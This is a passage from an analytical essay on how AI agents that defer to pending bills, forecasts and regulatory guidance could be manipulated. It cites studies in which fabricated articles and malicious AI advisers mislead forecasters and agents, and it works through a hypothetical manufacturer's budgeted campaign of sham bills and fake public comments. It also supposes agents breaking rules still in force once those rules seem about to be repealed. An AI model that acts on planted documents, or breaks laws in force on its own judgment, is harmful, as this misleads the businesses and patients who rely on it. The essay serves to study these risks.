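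Experiments suggest that current AI forecasters are easy to manipulate. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu, 2026) tested forecasting systems built on three small open models, using 500 questions with known answers and 17.4 million news articles. Adding one AI-written article per question moved 56 per cent of the forecasts across the 50 per cent line. Adding five moved 69 to 73 per cent across it, and shifted the estimated probability 13 to 22 points further than neutral articles did. The systems' Brier score, a measure of average squared error, rose from 0.18 to 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

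Larger models do not remove the problem. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested five frontier models with real market news. When the documents given to a simple forecaster included a fabricated article, the forecaster reversed 74 to 82 per cent of the predictions that had gone against the article. When asked to identify fabricated passages, the model flagged the fake but also nearly half of the genuine news. A combination of defences required 48 model calls instead of one and discarded two fifths of the genuine news. Even a perfect detector of fabrications would not flag a genuine bill.

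An AI system may also fail to act on doubts it can express. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six frontier models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, picking the best listing in an online marketplace without falling for a scam, and choosing which code change to accept. A second AI system advised the models as they worked. When its advice was malicious, average success fell by about 41 percentage points from a baseline of roughly 70 per cent. Yet when asked to rate the advised actions, the models reliably scored the harmful ones lower than the helpful ones.

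The researchers then added a procedure that used these ratings to update an estimate of the adviser's usefulness and decide whether to listen. This restored performance to about its baseline and kept most of the benefit of good advice. A wary forecaster would treat a company that keeps sponsoring doomed bills in much the same way. However, the experiment had only 24 tasks, and its adviser communicated directly with the agent, whereas a manufacturer's influence on a bill may be invisible.

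Suspecting strategy also requires attributing a motive. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that models attributed kinder motives to a whistleblower than people did. This is weak evidence about how models would judge a bill's sponsor, but it does not suggest that they tend to look for strategy.

### How long a distorted forecast lasts

Prediction markets provide better evidence on how long a distortion lasts, because researchers can distort prices at random and watch what happens. Traders in these markets buy shares that pay out if an event occurs, so the price estimates the event's probability. Anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it, and many economists concluded that manipulation would fade almost at once. In one early test, Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later.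 The bets' effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a site where users at the time traded a currency they could convert into charitable donations. They randomly assigned 817 markets to have their price raised by 5 percentage points, lowered by 5 points, or left alone. The gap between the raised and lowered groups started at 10 points and shrank to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The bets were small because the researchers excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

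They attribute this to traders treating the price itself as information. In their simulations, traders who stick to their own beliefs undo part of a shock, while those who adopt the market's estimate undo none of it. The field results fit this account. After a week, prices had reverted by 47 per cent where the forecasting site Metaculus offered an independent estimate of the same question and by 23 per cent where it did not, although the difference was only marginally significant. Reversion was 33 per cent in markets with many traders and 17 per cent in those with few. AI agents that consulted one another's forecasts, or the same market odds, could sustain a mistaken estimate in the same way.

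The researchers repeated the experiment with shocks of 4 points in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. The average bet cost $15.72. The gap between the raised and lowered prices shrank considerably over six days, perhaps faster than in the first experiment, but the raised prices stayed higher every day.

Moving a busy market costs far more. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) analysed 173.7 million trades on one of the largest prediction market sites. Where trading had a detectable effect on price, a five-point move typically went with about $21,800 of net buying or selling. Only about 1.4 per cent of sharp moves led to a mention of the market's odds in the news within a week. Dividing the typical cost by the chance of a mention gives roughly $0.7 million to $1 million per move that gets into the news, in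 both obscure and prominent markets, and $455,000 for political markets as a group.

The trades behind these sums may have reflected real news, so the sums don't show what a successful manipulation would cost. They also overstate what a manipulator would lose, since a trader can sell the shares again. If an agent read market odds directly, the manipulator wouldn't need a mention in the news, and the relevant figure would be closer to the first sum. In the invented pump example, steering brings in $6 million before costs, so even spending $1 million on it would be worthwhile.

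Operators can change the rules once they notice gaming. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that traders were manipulating the cryptocurrency prices that decided certain Polymarket bets. In July 2026, weeks after the press reported the finding, Polymarket announced that it would settle those bets on an average price over time, and the manipulation fell sharply. The researchers had a measurable pattern in prices. A rise in strategic filing would be harder to spot, because a doomed bill may take a year or two to fail and sincere legislators file doomed bills too.

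A careful agent can check a forecast about a bill against the legislature's public record of the bill's progress, and a later vote may settle the matter. But the forecast lacks one of the main forces that corrects market prices, because nobody earns a trading profit by showing a hospital's agent that a bill is unlikely to pass. Even a brief distortion may be enough to change a purchase. A hospital that replaces its pumps once in ten years makes the decision in a few weeks, so a forecast that is wrong for those weeks can determine which pumps it uses for the next decade.

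## Filing bills to create the appearance of coming law

A legislature's public record is the best place to check a forecast about a bill, but adding a bill to that record takes little support. A company that wants AI agents to expect a ban needs someone to draft the bill and a legislator willing to file it. Reporters and bill trackers may then spread the text at no cost to the company.

### From a draft to an agent's estimate

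Drafting a bill used to take a lawyer at least several hours, but a language model can now produce a passable one in minutes. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Nobody seems to have measured how common AI-written bills are in state legislatures. They may not change much, because interest groups were already giving legislators finished bills for free.

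A sponsor's name can be very weak evidence that a bill has support. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published an investigation of bills that American legislators had copied from interest groups. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania state representative, was stunned to learn from the reporters that he had sponsored 72 of them. He was the primary sponsor of only one, and members of his chamber recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's wording and its author. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District of Columbia's non-voting delegate, as a sponsor of 2,130 measures since January 2025, more than any other House member.

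Filing a bill takes almost no effort and does not oblige the chamber to act. News coverage often blurs the difference between a proposal and a rule. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a press release from a technology trade association, reports that nearly every state in session introduced AI legislation, then refers in the next sentence to "the new state regulations". Some of the bills had become law by then, but most had not.

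Trackers, which list pending bills for lawyers and lobbyists, vary in how much they show about a bill's progress. The law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers bills introduced in the current sessions and groups them by subject, under headings like "Restrictions on Developers and Deployers". An agent that retrieved a single entry might learn what the bill would restrict but not whether it had ever had a hearing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) highlights bills that are advancing through a first chamber, which leaves out most of those with little chance of passing.

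An AI agent that counts bills to judge whether a law is coming can be wrong even when every sponsor is sincere. In June 2026 two members of Congress released a 269-page draft AI law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026) explains that they split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. One proposal therefore appeared in the record 11 times. By mid-September none of the bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

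The later legislative steps are better evidence of support because they are harder for an outsider to arrange. A hearing takes committee time, and a floor vote requires a majority to take a public position. Even then, the bill may fail. The research institute LawAI notes that Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on AI discrimination that the legislature had passed. A veto doesn't always stop a bill's backers, though. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), the backers of a vetoed California bill on children and chatbots turned it into a ballot initiative.

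### How often bills become law

Most bills do not become law. MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for paying clients, reports in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* that on average under 15 per cent of state bills are enacted. Its counts of AI bills give a similar rate. Niparko (2026), in *AI Regulation in 2026*, gives a somewhat higher rate for 2026, using figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures. The rate in Congress is far lower.

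| Bills | Introduced | Enacted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI bills, 2024 | 635 | 99 | 16% | MultiState |
| State AI bills, 2025 | 1,208 | 145 | 12% | MultiState |
| State AI bills, 2026 to November | 1,539 | 280 | 18% | Niparko |
| Congress, all subjects, 2023–24 | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% | LegiScan |
| Congress, all subjects, 2025 to November 2026 | 19,835 | 140 | 0.7% | LegiScan |

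The apparent rise in 2026 may partly reflect different methods of counting. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 159 state AI laws for 2025, while MultiState counted 145. For the first half of 2026, Brennen counted 109, while the Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) counted 84. The figures for Congress also come from unusual years. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) ranked the 2023–24 Congress as the least productive since at least the 1980s by number of bills signed into law. LegiScan's count shows that 2.8 per cent of bills in the 2009–10 Congress became law.

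An agent that applied one of these averages to a particular bill could be badly wrong. MultiState's total includes bills that set up study committees or fund AI education, which legislators can support with little political risk. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* reports that only 28 of that year's new laws imposed requirements on private companies. But chatbot bills, many of which restrict companies, became law at about the same rate as the average state bill. Brennen counted more than 100 introduced in 2026 and 14 enacted by July.

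States also differ widely in the share of AI bills they enact. AEI's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* looked at bills on the five most common topics in 2025. New York considered 76 and passed relatively few, whereas Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. A bill filed in Texas is therefore stronger evidence of coming law than one filed in New York.

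A bill that passes may also have changed greatly since it was filed. The first draft of Texas's AI law, introduced in December 2024, resembled Colorado's broad AI Act. According to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), the version that took effect in January 2026 is not a true general AI law, and Colorado has since replaced its act with a narrower one. An agent in Texas that had started following the first draft would have obeyed some rules that never took effect.

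### Copied bills

A model bill is a text that an interest group writes for legislators to copy. For the 2019 investigation, reporters used an algorithm to compare nearly a million bills with known model bills. They found that over eight years legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models, and that more than 2,100 of these had become law. More than 4,000 of the copies benefited industry. These figures are minimums because the algorithm missed bills that used a model's idea in different words. A separate analysis by the Center for Public Integrity found tens of thousands of bills with identical phrases.

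Nobody appears to have repeated the count on that scale. The National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* describes a tool the Center's reporters built that lets users search other states for language from one bill. Language models make it easy to reword a bill for each state, which would defeat a search for identical wording, though another model might still detect the shared idea.

Model bills would suit a company that wanted to influence AI agents discreetly, because no one has to register as a lobbyist to supply one and the bill does not appear on expense reports. A bill's title can also mislead. The Asbestos Transparency Act, which legislators introduced in at least 32 states and enacted in 12, made people with asbestos-related cancer seek money from a compensation trust before they could sue a company. It did not require companies to disclose which products contained asbestos.

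But an agent should not assume that a copied bill will fail. About 21 per cent of the copies became law, which is above MultiState's average for state bills. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and because groups with long-standing ties to legislators wrote many of the model bills. A manufacturer with one bill and no such ties would probably do worse. Copying is not a sign of bad faith either. Some model bills made it easier for soldiers to vote or increased penalties for human trafficking, and advocates routinely help to write bills openly. The Transparency Coalition reports advising bill authors and giving expert testimony in more than 25 states in the first half of 2026.

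### Restrictive, permissive and contradictory bills

The pump manufacturer would want a restrictive bill, one that makes agents avoid a rival's product. If agents avoid it mistakenly, the refurbishers lose sales and the hospitals pay more than they need to.

A permissive bill, which would repeal or loosen an existing rule, could lead agents to relax their compliance before the rule changes. This is potentially worse, because the agent would be breaking a law still in force. It should also be easier to prevent, since law-following agents are meant to obey the law in force. However, the proposal for such agents allows them to take some legal risk, and an agent might judge that nobody will enforce a rule that is about to disappear. The federal AI package is a realistic example. For three years, it would override state laws on how companies build AI models, including, according to one sponsor's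 office, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A developer's agent that treated the package as nearly settled might stop preparing the summaries while California still required them.

Filing contradictory bills could help someone who gains from delay. If one bill would ban refurbished pumps and another would require hospitals to consider them, an AI agent might refer every purchase to a human manager, who may reorder from the usual supplier. If the agent instead refuses a purchase whenever any single norm against it carries enough weight, it will react to the proposed ban regardless of the other bill.

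Companies already complain about conflicting state rules, which Jones says raise compliance costs and create legal uncertainty. Jones's association wants a uniform national approach, so it has an interest in stressing the confusion. There is no sign that anyone has filed contradictory bills to confuse an AI system.

### Early compliance and a bill's chances

People also act on laws that may never pass, sometimes to make sure that they don't. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, argues that because campaigning for a law is costly, nobody will start a campaign if firms already restrain themselves enough that the law would add little. The firms may then face weaker limits than the law would have set. The paper also found that firms cut their toxic releases more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation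 groups, was greater. This measure is indirect, because members of such groups may also put pressure on firms as customers or neighbours.

AI companies have made a similar offer. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in September 2026 to endorse self-regulation over government oversight, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign a series of AI bills.

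Legislators may respond to threatened rules too. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but exempted some subjects, including child safety and data centres. Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 2026, down from 39 at the same point a year earlier, and that the new laws had shifted towards exempted subjects. Brennen treats the order as only a possible cause, since child safety and data centres would probably have attracted attention anyway.

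If AI agents complied with a bill early, they might affect its chances in either direction. One argument is that they would help it pass by making its rule look normal. If thousands of hospitals had already stopped buying refurbished pumps, a ban would seem only to confirm existing practice, and few buyers would have a reason to oppose it. There is some evidence that rules gain momentum in this way after states enact them. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and most of the 14 chatbot laws of 2026 built on those two. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, set out to pass its "Right to Try" bill on experimental drugs in as many states as possible to put pressure on Congress. It succeeded in 41 states, and Congress passed a version in 2018. Neither example shows a rule gaining support because people obeyed it while it was still a bill.

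The opposing argument, which follows from Maxwell and his colleagues' model, is that early compliance removes the need for the law. A Wisconsin campus speech bill, copied almost word for word from a Goldwater model bill, failed to pass. Its supporters still got much of what they wanted, because the state put the bill's ideas into new university rules.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on who is behind the bill. A patients' group worried about badly restored pumps has little left to campaign for once hospitals stop buying them. The manufacturer still wants the statute, because a software update could send the agents back to refurbished pumps overnight. In the invented figures used earlier, steering agents brings in $6 million before costs and a statutory ban is worth $60 million, so a ban would add $54 million even if the manufacturer had already gained the $6 million. An $8 million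 campaign that raised the chance of passage by 25 percentage points would then net $5.5 million on average. Early compliance by agents would therefore do little to discourage a commercial sponsor, and it could weaken the sponsor's opponents.

### The pending ordinance doctrine

American zoning law offers the closest precedent for enforcing a rule before its adoption. Under the pending ordinance doctrine, a local government may refuse a building permit because of a zoning change it is still considering.

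The leading Pennsylvania case is the state Supreme Court's *Boron Oil Co. v. Kimple* (1971). The borough of Beaver began work on a new zoning scheme in 1966. On 8 July 1968 its zoning commission advertised a public meeting on a draft ordinance, which anyone could inspect from the following week. On 22 July, two days before the meeting, Boron Oil applied for a permit to build a petrol station on land it owned. The existing rules allowed the station but the draft did not, and the borough refused the permit the next day. It adopted the ordinance in January 1969.

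Boron Oil argued that an ordinance should count as pending only once it was formally before the borough council, because otherwise a landowner might wait years for a decision. The court disagreed. Under the company's rule, owners who saw the draft advertised could rush to get permits before the council took it up, and the town would be left with the buildings it was trying to prevent. In *Sherman v. Reavis*, for example, a South Carolina case about billboards, the applicants admitted in court that they had sought their permit to get round a pending ordinance, and the court upheld the refusal.

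The Pennsylvania court saw that towns could abuse the doctrine too, since a town that wanted to stop all building could announce a new ordinance and never finish it. A refusal is therefore proper only if the town starts in good faith, for a permissible purpose, and then considers the change "with reasonable dispatch". In a later case, the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (1979) considered an ordinance that a borough had advertised in April 1976 and adopted in May 1977. It thought a refusal based on an ordinance pending for so long would be "of doubtful validity".

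Pennsylvania's legislature has since limited the pending ordinance doctrine further through exceptions in the state's planning code, according to The Legal Intelligencer. National Law Review's *Commonwealth Court Restricts the Pending Ordinance Doctrine* describes a case in which two companies applied to build a warehouse in a district that allowed one, after the township had advertised a change that would exclude warehouses. The court sided with the companies. According to a Florida Senate analysis, some Florida courts and local governments have adopted the doctrine, but many states decide permit applications under the law in force when they are filed, so a pending restriction is not a ground for refusal.

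The doctrine gives limited support to AI agents that act on pending bills. In *Boron Oil*, the public body responsible for zoning had proposed the change after two years of work on a plan for the whole borough, and nobody suggested that it was targeting one company. A pending bill, however, may come from a single legislator who filed it on behalf of a manufacturer. Boron Oil could also challenge the permit refusal in court, whereas a refurbisher may never learn that an agent rejected its pumps. And the doctrine, as the court stated it, lets a town refuse a permit because of a pending restriction but does not let a builder ignore a rule that the town may soon repeal.

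### Ten bills against refurbished pumps

Suppose the manufacturer drafts a ban on refurbished infusion pumps and finds one legislator in each of ten states to file it. None of the bills has a co-sponsor or a hearing. The $300,000 budget assumed earlier would allow $30,000 per state, mostly for finding sponsors and publicising the bills.

The effect of filing many bills on a hospital's agent depends on whether its deference rule adds their weights together, which its developer may never have considered. Under the status-based rule described earlier, a filed bill has a weight of 0.1 and the agent refuses at 0.4. An agent that considers each bill separately keeps buying refurbished pumps, but one that adds the weights refuses, because ten filed bills come to 1, the same as an act in force.

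A forecast-based rule with a cut-off of 10 per cent is also vulnerable. An agent that looked up how often state bills pass might find MultiState's "less than 15%", treat it as 15 per cent, and refuse refurbished pumps in all ten states. A more careful agent would notice that only the sponsors support these bills. If it estimated their chance of passing at 1 per cent, it would keep buying the pumps.

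The agent could also confuse the chance of a ban in its own state with the chance of a ban somewhere. If each bill had a 15 per cent chance, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

A headline saying that a ban is likely somewhere in the country would then be accurate, although a hospital in any one of the states would face only a 15 per cent risk. If the risk were 1 per cent in each state, the chance of at least one ban would fall to about 10 per cent. Both calculations assume that the states' decisions are independent, which is doubtful because ten copies of one text, promoted by one company, will tend to succeed or fail together. A hospital group with sites in all ten states may have good reason to ask about a ban anywhere if it wants to use the same pumps everywhere.

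The bills would not necessarily expire quickly. MultiState counts 44 states that entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, and 23 of them let bills carry over from the first. In those states a bill can stay pending for most of two years without anyone working on it, the kind of delay that the "reasonable dispatch" standard rules out in zoning. By that standard, none of the ten bills should count. If a committee in one state approved the ban and sent it to the floor, the agent would have grounds to warn hospitals in that state before they made ten-year commitments.

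Even a ban that was certain to pass might not give an agent reason to refuse. New zoning usually leaves existing uses alone, so landowners hurry to get permits before it takes effect. Similarly, if the pump bill banned only future sales, hospitals could keep the refurbished pumps they already had, and an agent that expected the bill to pass should advise buying more now. To influence agents that read the text closely, the manufacturer's bill would have to ban the use of refurbished pumps as well as their sale. Hospitals would oppose such a ban because it would force them to discard working equipment, and they might well defeat the bill, though that would matter little to a manufacturer that had never needed it to pass.

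## Shaping regulators' guidance, codes and standards

The pump manufacturer could also approach the medical device regulator, which can publish advice against refurbished pumps without a legislative vote. Official advice usually draws on more expertise than a bill filed as a favour, and many companies already treat it as if it were law.

### Why companies obey guidance

US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before they can make it binding, a procedure called notice and comment. They can issue guidance, which explains how they read the law or plan to use their discretion, without that step. The usual justification is that guidance isn't binding. Guidance takes many forms, including circulars, fact sheets and interpretive letters, and by some estimates an agency's guidance fills 20 to 200 times as many pages as its regulations.

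The legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo studied whether people are really free to ignore agency guidance. He interviewed 135 people across eight areas of regulation. About half worked in industry and a quarter in the agencies, and most of the others came from campaign groups and unions. He published the research in *Federal Agency Guidance* (2017), a report to a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, and in a longer article, *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019).

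Parrillo found that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance. The pressure is strongest when they need an agency's approval to sell a product, because a refusal or a long delay can be very costly. A former senior official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said the way to get a product approved is to find out what the FDA wants, then "do it and don't argue". A trade association official said that companies seeking approval almost always follow even draft guidance still open for comment, because it shows the agency's latest thinking.

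Companies that an agency inspects regularly also follow guidance to earn goodwill, because they expect to break some rule eventually. Many employ compliance officers, whose training and careers encourage them to stay on good terms with the regulator. And an investigation can be expensive even for a company that wins.

Obedience to guidance is weaker where these pressures are weaker. A pesticide maker will do almost anything the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asks before its product is registered, but once it has the registration, an official said, it can answer "thanks, we're not interested". Most employers feel little pressure to follow workplace safety guidance. Parrillo found interviewees by asking well-connected people for names, so the study cannot show how common obedience is, but it explains convincingly when to expect obedience.

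The companies comply mostly because the agency can hurt them, not out of deference, and an AI agent that cared only about its principal's interests would do the same when preparing an application to the FDA. A hospital choosing between two lawful pumps does not need the device regulator's permission. But a model that has learned from thousands of compliance manuals that companies follow guidance might still follow it when choosing a pump for the hospital. Nobody has tested whether models do this.

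### Appalachian Power v. EPA

Under a 1992 EPA regulation, state authorities issuing permits to factories and power plants had to require periodic monitoring of emissions where existing standards required none. *Periodic Monitoring Guidance for Title V Operating Permits Programs* (Schaeffer and Seitz, 1998), a 19-page document issued by two EPA officials, instructed states to check whether existing monitoring was good enough and to require more if it was not. Power companies and industry associations challenged the guidance in court.

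The appeals court in Washington ruled for them. Randolph (2000), in *Appalachian Power Company, et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, described a familiar pattern in which Congress passes a broad statute, the agency adds broad regulations, and over the years its memoranda fill in and often expand what those regulations demand. In this way, "Law is made, without notice and comment, without public participation".

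The EPA's guidance ended with a disclaimer that it created no enforceable rights. The D.C. Circuit (2000) dismissed this as boilerplate that the agency had added to all its guidance since 1991, and said that everything before it read "like a ukase", a tsar's decree. According to the companies, state officials were already using the guidance to insist on continuous smoke monitors where the standard called for a trained observer. The court set the guidance aside.

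Under the court's test, guidance is binding in practice if the agency treats it like a regulation, for example by basing enforcement on it. The test concerns the agency's conduct, so a refurbisher would probably have no case against a device regulator if hospitals' AI agents treated the regulator's advice as binding but the regulator did not.

Agencies have since become more careful about wording. Eric Schaeffer, one of the two officials who signed the 1998 guidance, later told Parrillo that the EPA's lawyers know to include a disclaimer and that it usually satisfies a court. But a disclaimer protects only readers who see it. The EPA has kept the 1998 guidance online as a historical document, with a notice at the top that the court set it aside, but a search tool that returned only a passage from the middle would omit the notice.

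### Requests, drafts and letters

An interested party can start by asking a regulator to issue guidance. The FDA's regulations let anyone suggest a topic or submit a complete draft for the agency to consider. This helps an agency with few staff, but the company with the most at stake is the most likely to do the work. Even an honest choice of topic can favour that company. For example, a regulator that investigates only the failures of refurbished pumps will publish nothing about the failures of new ones, which benefits companies that sell new pumps.

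A regulator may also refuse what companies ask for. Some medical device makers pressed for tighter rules on independent repair companies, but in a 2018 report to Congress the FDA concluded that the available evidence did not justify new requirements. It found that many complaints about bad servicing concerned remanufacturing, which changes a device significantly and which the agency already regulated.

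A company can get an informal letter with even less involvement from the regulator, by describing a situation and asking how officials would view it. Because the company chooses the facts, it can describe a badly refurbished pump and get a worried reply. Under FDA rules, an employee's informal advice is only that person's best judgment and does not commit the agency. But if the company posts the reply on its website without the question, an AI agent may take it as the regulator's view of all refurbished pumps.

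None of this has to be improper. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss warn that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. By their standard, the accuser must set out a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. Evidence that a company met a regulator and later liked the outcome isn't enough, since the company may have been right.

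Steering AI agents may not require capturing the regulator. A draft that the regulator later rejects could still affect purchases while it is on the regulator's website.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The agency received more than 22 million public comments. Arbel (2021) reports that the New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

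According to The Republic's *NY AG*, an industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each. The campaign hired companies that collect consumers' details for marketers. They were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most of them invented people's consent instead. On the other side of the debate, one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments supporting the rules, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

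Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million, but the broadband companies paid no penalty. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reports that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, although those running the campaign had ignored warning signs. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that some of the firms involved had also sent more than a million comments and messages in other policy disputes.

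By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this case shows that the industry wanted the repeal and acted to get it, but not that the fake comments caused it. Fierce Network reports that the campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover". Such cover would be most useful to Pai if he had already decided on the repeal. Agencies are also supposed to consider the arguments in comments rather than the number of comments.

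An AI agent might still count the comments if it searched for signs of a coming rule and found a summary reporting overwhelming public support. The FCC was regulating a famous subject. A draft notice about infusion pumps would attract far less attention, so a few hundred comments might dominate its record. The $300,000 budget assumed for the manufacturer would buy 600,000 comments at 50 cents each.

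In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier point out that investigators caught the net neutrality fraud because it was fairly crude, and warn that AI can write large numbers of comments that seem genuine. Current models can easily give each invented nurse a different hospital and a different story about a faulty pump.

### The EU's code and standards

Companies played a more open part in writing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of these models, and following the voluntary code is one way to show compliance. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, which ran from September 2024 to July 2025. Independent experts chaired it, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part.

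Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, claimed in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that the large developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak, and that this weakened the text. The Commission replied that all participants had the same opportunity to engage. The AI Act also gave the Commission a legal basis for working closely with developers, since it lets the AI Office invite them to help draw up codes and gives civil society and academics a supporting role.

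It is easier to show that the companies had access than that they captured the process. Meta refused to sign the finished code, complaining that it went beyond the Act, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. Meta's refusal makes it harder to argue that the industry got its way, although a company can weaken a text and still dislike the result.

Companies that sign the code might also follow it outside Europe. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite an argument that its safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would be costly for a developer.

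Technical standards raise a similar problem. Once the Commission accepts a European standard under the AI Act and publishes a reference to it, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A joint committee of two European standards bodies is writing these standards. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the committee and found that 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies. Defenders of the system rightly answer that experts join through national standards bodies, that decisions need broad agreement, and that companies hold much of the necessary knowledge. But committee work takes years of unpaid time, which a large company can give more easily than a patients' group can.

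Non-binding texts matter even more where there is little law to compare them with. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier AI developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and definitions appeared mostly in guidance and strategy documents. An AI agent looking for the term's meaning in one of these jurisdictions would often have to rely on a non-binding text, so whoever influenced the definition would influence how the agent read the law.

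### When company practice becomes the standard

Companies can also change what a law means by how they comply with it, without approaching a regulator. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this legal endogeneity. A vague law leaves companies unsure how to comply, so they adopt visible measures such as a written policy or a complaints procedure. Other companies copy these measures, professional advisers recommend them, and eventually judges treat them as evidence of compliance, whether or not they work.

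In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 US federal court opinions about employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They made this inference most often when the person suing had little power.

AI agents could speed up this process. Suppose the manufacturer persuades a few large hospital groups to adopt a policy of buying only new pumps. Consultants copy the policy, and agents at other hospitals treat it as good practice and follow it. A standards committee that surveys hospitals a year later would find most avoid refurbished pumps, and might write this into the next edition of its standard. The agents would then defer to a standard based largely on their own purchases. The evidence for each step comes from human institutions,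 and nobody has observed the whole loop with AI agents.

### The White House accord

The United States is developing new soft law through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

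At the start of December those standards were still to come, so an AI agent asked about them could find only forecasts and proposals. A company that wants lenient standards has reason to publish its own procedures now and describe them as what the accord requires. If other companies and their agents adopt that description, the official text may follow it.

Several of the six companies also write the specifications that shape how their models treat such documents, so they influence both the standard and the weight their models give it. There is no evidence that any of them has used its influence over one to affect the other, and a developer might reasonably want its models to respect its safety commitments.

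### Advice that AI agents treat as law

States could deliberately give a non-binding text this kind of force. Under the proposal in *Treaty-Following AI*, the text that agents follow need not be a formal treaty. Two governments could issue a joint statement that does not legally bind them and design their agents to comply with it as strictly as if it did.

Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest this might be a third kind of commitment, between hard and soft law. A minister could depart from the statement without breaking international law, but the ministry's agents would refuse to help. It is unclear which rules the agents should use to interpret the text, since the Vienna Convention's rules formally cover only treaties. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave these questions open.

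Governments that set up such an arrangement would at least have chosen it, but a hospital whose AI agent treats a regulator's advice as law may not know that anyone made that choice. Kolt and colleagues base much of their case for aligning AI with law on the fact that law is made through transparent and publicly accountable processes. Guidance is often made without such processes, which matters little while people remain free to ignore it.

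Parrillo's interviews show that people often cannot decide against following guidance, and that agencies often do not listen to those with a good reason to do something else. The usual defence of guidance, that it is only advice, assumes that both are possible. Agencies are mostly not acting in bad faith. If an agency makes an exception for one company, that company's competitors complain or ask for the same treatment, and each request takes up officials' time. Parrillo recommends that agencies explain each exception in writing and then apply it to similar cases, building a public record of exceptions.

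An AI agent that silently follows guidance would weaken the defence further. It would not ask for an exception, so the regulator would not learn that its advice fitted some cases badly, and no record of exceptions would develop. The regulator might take the lack of complaints as a sign that the advice was sound.

Guidance can also relax a rule, for instance by announcing that inspectors will give certain violations low priority. Companies happily follow such guidance, and Parrillo notes that the people the rule protects are rarely present when an agency applies it to a particular case. As with a bill to loosen a rule, an AI agent might take the announcement as permission to break the rule. A refurbisher might seek such an announcement about the testing of restored pumps, and patients would bear the risk.

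### A draft notice on infusion pumps

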